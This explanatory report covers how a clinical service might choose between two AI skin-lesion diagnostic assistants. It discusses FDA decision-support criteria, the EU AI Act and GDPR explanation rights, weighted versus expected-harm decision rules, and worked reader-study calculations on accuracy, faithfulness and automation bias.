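US federal law exempts clinical software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines. It must support a health professional's decisions. The professional must be able to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

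The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets these criteria in non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one from 6 January.

A and B both analyse photographs of skin, so they fail the first criterion and are devices however good their explanations are. The FDA counts dermatology pictures as medical images, along with any other picture that software analyses for a medical purpose. Software that makes recommendations directly to patients is also a device. The service should ask each vendor what FDA authorisation it has, and whether it covers photographs patients take at home.

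The fourth criterion matters for assistants that work from text. The FDA (2026) recommends that vendors meet it by stating the intended users and patients, describing the required inputs, and explaining in plain language how they developed and tested the software. The test results should let a clinician judge whether the software suits their patients. The output should also include relevant facts about the patient and anything missing or unexpected in the data.

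Most of this is information about testing, which London's side also wants clinicians to have. The FDA adds that seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient helps clinicians, but it does not ask vendors to test whether the stated reasons drove the answer. It also does not require vendors to show that clinicians review the basis for a recommendation, although it notes that some developers may need usability testing. Software that meets all four criteria avoids device regulation, so vendors have a commercial reason to make its recommendations look easy to review.

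The FDA excludes software for urgent decisions from the exemption because clinicians would not have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice or miss something the software didn't mention.

The January revision relaxed the policy on single answers. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. One of its examples is software that uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results to give a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. A notched mole with two colours has more than one plausible diagnosis, so a single-diagnosis display like A's would not qualify even if the assistant worked from a written description. The law firm Covington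 concludes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the revision keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

### What EU law requires, and when

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that sells an AI system in the EU, wherever the company is based, as Article 2 makes clear in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. Two articles on "high-risk" systems bear on explanations:

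- **Article 13** requires enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output, and instructions that state its accuracy and limitations.
- **Article 14** requires that people can oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override its output.

Neither article requires a particular kind of explanation, such as a heat map or a written rationale.

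*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements in July 2026. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that need an outside assessment under EU safety law, which includes most diagnostic software. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as triage of emergency patients.

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private service that buys an assistant in 2027 may therefore never benefit from Articles 13 and 14, so it should write its requirements into the contract.

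The 2028 date could also change. Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, an update from another law firm, reports that the Council and the Parliament agreed in May 2026 to keep medical devices fully within the AI Act. But a separate proposal to revise the device rules would exempt AI medical devices from the high-risk requirements and let the European Commission adopt specific rules for them later, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. The Parliament plans to vote in December 2026 on simplifying the device rules, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026).

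The duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI has applied since 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the July postponement did not cover this duty. An assistant that interviews patients by chat in the EU therefore has to make clear that it is an AI, but it does not have to explain its diagnosis.

### What patients can claim

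Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes this right as covering high-risk systems in general, but it covers only those listed in Annex III. The woman with the mole could not use it, because her assistant is high-risk as a result of being a medical device and is not on that list. A patient whom triage software placed too low in an emergency queue might be able to use it once the rules for Annex III systems apply.

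Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also provides safeguards for people subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, including a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. Ankolekar points out that most clinical AI falls outside this article because a clinician formally makes the decision. The clinician's review protects patients but weakens their legal claim to an explanation, even if the clinician approved the software's answer without much thought.

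In the United States, the FDA's guidance covers which software counts as a device and gives patients no right to an explanation. In either place, the woman's most practical option is to ask her practitioner why they think the mole is or isn't dangerous.

The service can promise more than the law requires. Ankolekar suggests telling patients what the system recommends, how confident it is, its main limitations and the alternatives, then checking whether they can answer questions about these points. These checks matter because 22% to 58% of EU citizens report difficulty finding, understanding or using health information.

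### Three ways to decide

The service could set minimum standards first and compare only the products that meet them. For example, it could require an assistant to find at least 85% of melanomas and to be right on at least 80% of lesions in each skin-tone group. On the original 200 lesions, A found 31 of 40 melanomas (78%) and was right on 20 of 30 lesions on darker skin (67%), so it would fail both standards. B would pass both, with 36 of 40 (90%) and 26 of 30 (87%).

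This rule stops a product with a good average from passing despite a dangerous weakness, but it is unreliable when samples are small. A's true rate for finding melanomas could be from about 63% to 88%, so A may meet the standard after all. B's could be as low as 77%. When a result is this close to the standard, the service should test more melanomas before rejecting or accepting a product. It also needs to decide in advance what to do if neither product passes.

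A weighted score is easier to present to a purchasing committee. Suppose the service scores the products out of 100 on four measures:

| Measure | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 90 | 88 |
| Rubric score | 20% | 94 | 92 |
| Practitioners' preference | 20% | 80 | 50 |
| Faithfulness tests | 10% | 30 | 75 |
| **Weighted total** | | **82.8** | **79.9** |

A wins despite scoring poorly on faithfulness. Accuracy has the largest weight but adds only 1.0 point to A's lead, while preference adds 6.0, because the products differ far more on preference. Rubric scores tend to cluster near the top of the scale, so they have little effect whatever their weight. If the service swapped the weights of preference and faithfulness, B would win by 4.6 points. The total can also count a reader's opinion of an explanation twice, because a reader who prefers an explanation may also give it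 a higher rubric score.

Under the third rule, expected harm, the service estimates how many errors of each kind its practitioners would make with each product, multiplies each number by how serious that kind of error is, and chooses the product with the lower total. The rule does not score explanations, which affect the total only through the decisions that readers make with them. It best fits the purpose of buying an assistant, but needs a reader study and an explicit judgment about how bad each kind of error is.

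The service should combine the first and third rules. It can use minimum standards to exclude products with a serious weakness, such as explanations that often leave out what drove the answer, because a reader study on today's cases may not reveal the harm from that weakness. It can then choose between the remaining products by expected harm.

### When the software makes fewer mistakes

In the earlier reader-study example, B's team had a two-point lead because practitioners caught 40% of B's errors and only 10% of A's. Suppose that new versions of A and B are right 98% and 96% of the time, and that practitioners still catch errors at those rates and make the right diagnosis in 92% of cases where the software is right.

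- A: 0.98 × 0.92 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 90.4%
- B: 0.96 × 0.92 + 0.04 × 0.40 = 89.9%

A's team now leads, although the gap between the two assistants is still two points. In general, A's lead is

0.52 × (A's accuracy − B's accuracy) − 0.30 × A's error rate

The 0.52 is the team's average loss when B is wrong on a case that A would have got right. The 0.30 is the extra share of errors that practitioners catch with B. When A is 90% accurate and B is 88% accurate, there are enough errors to catch that B's explanations outweigh its lower accuracy. At 98% and 96%, B makes twice as many errors as A, and its explanations can't make up for the difference. With these catch rates, the team does better with B only if B makes fewer than about 1.6 times as many errors as A.

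Even when B's team stays ahead, its lead shrinks as the assistants make fewer errors. If both original assistants made a fifth as many errors, A would be right 98% of the time and B 97.6%, and B's team would lead by 0.4 points instead of 2.0.

A's new lead is also only 0.4 points, or about four patients in 1,000, which is too small for a reader study of realistic size to confirm. Practitioners might also behave differently than before. Someone who reviews 40 cases a day with a system that is right 98% of the time would see fewer than one error a day, and might stop looking for errors.

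The choice can change again if some errors are much worse than others. Suppose that one lesion in five is a melanoma, as in the test set, and that the new versions make roughly the same mix of errors as the old ones. For every 1,000 lesions, A's 20 errors would be 9 missed melanomas and 11 false alarms, and B's 40 would be 7 and 33. If practitioners catch both kinds of error equally often, the results are as follows:

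| Per 1,000 lesions | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas that the team misses | 23.4 | 19.6 |
| False alarms from the team | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| All wrong diagnoses | 96.4 | 100.8 |
| Harm, if one missed melanoma equals ten false alarms | 307 | 278 |

The team using B makes more mistakes but does less harm because of B's explanations. If practitioners caught only 10% of B's errors, as they do with A's, B's harm score would be 308, practically the same as A's.

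This result depends on how common melanoma is. If only 2% of the lesions were melanomas, a missed melanoma would have to count as more than about 27 false alarms for B to do less harm. That weight is defensible, since a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary biopsy and a missed melanoma can be fatal. The service should agree on the weight before it sees the results, and it should use the share of melanomas among its own patients.

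### How the choice goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to reward persuasiveness, for example by letting practitioners try both products and vote for a favourite. Their preference can help predict whether they will use a product at all, so it could break a tie, but it should not outweigh evidence about the decisions they make with each product.

Averaging can hide a failed test, such as system A's result on darker skin. A purchasing report should therefore list the result for each minimum standard and put any failures on the first page.

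Another mistake is to rely on old results after the vendor updates the software. Suppose a new version of A corrects eight of the old version's 20 errors on the test lesions but makes four new ones, two of them missed melanomas. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, but practitioners who had learned where the old version went wrong would not expect the new errors.

A also has two models that its vendor can update separately. If only the language model that writes the rationales changes, the diagnoses stay the same, so the service could skip the accuracy test, but it would need to score the new rationales and repeat a small reader study that includes wrong diagnoses. If either product's classifier changes, the service should also repeat the accuracy and faithfulness tests. The contract should require the vendor to announce both kinds of update and keep the old version running until the service has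 finished testing the new one.
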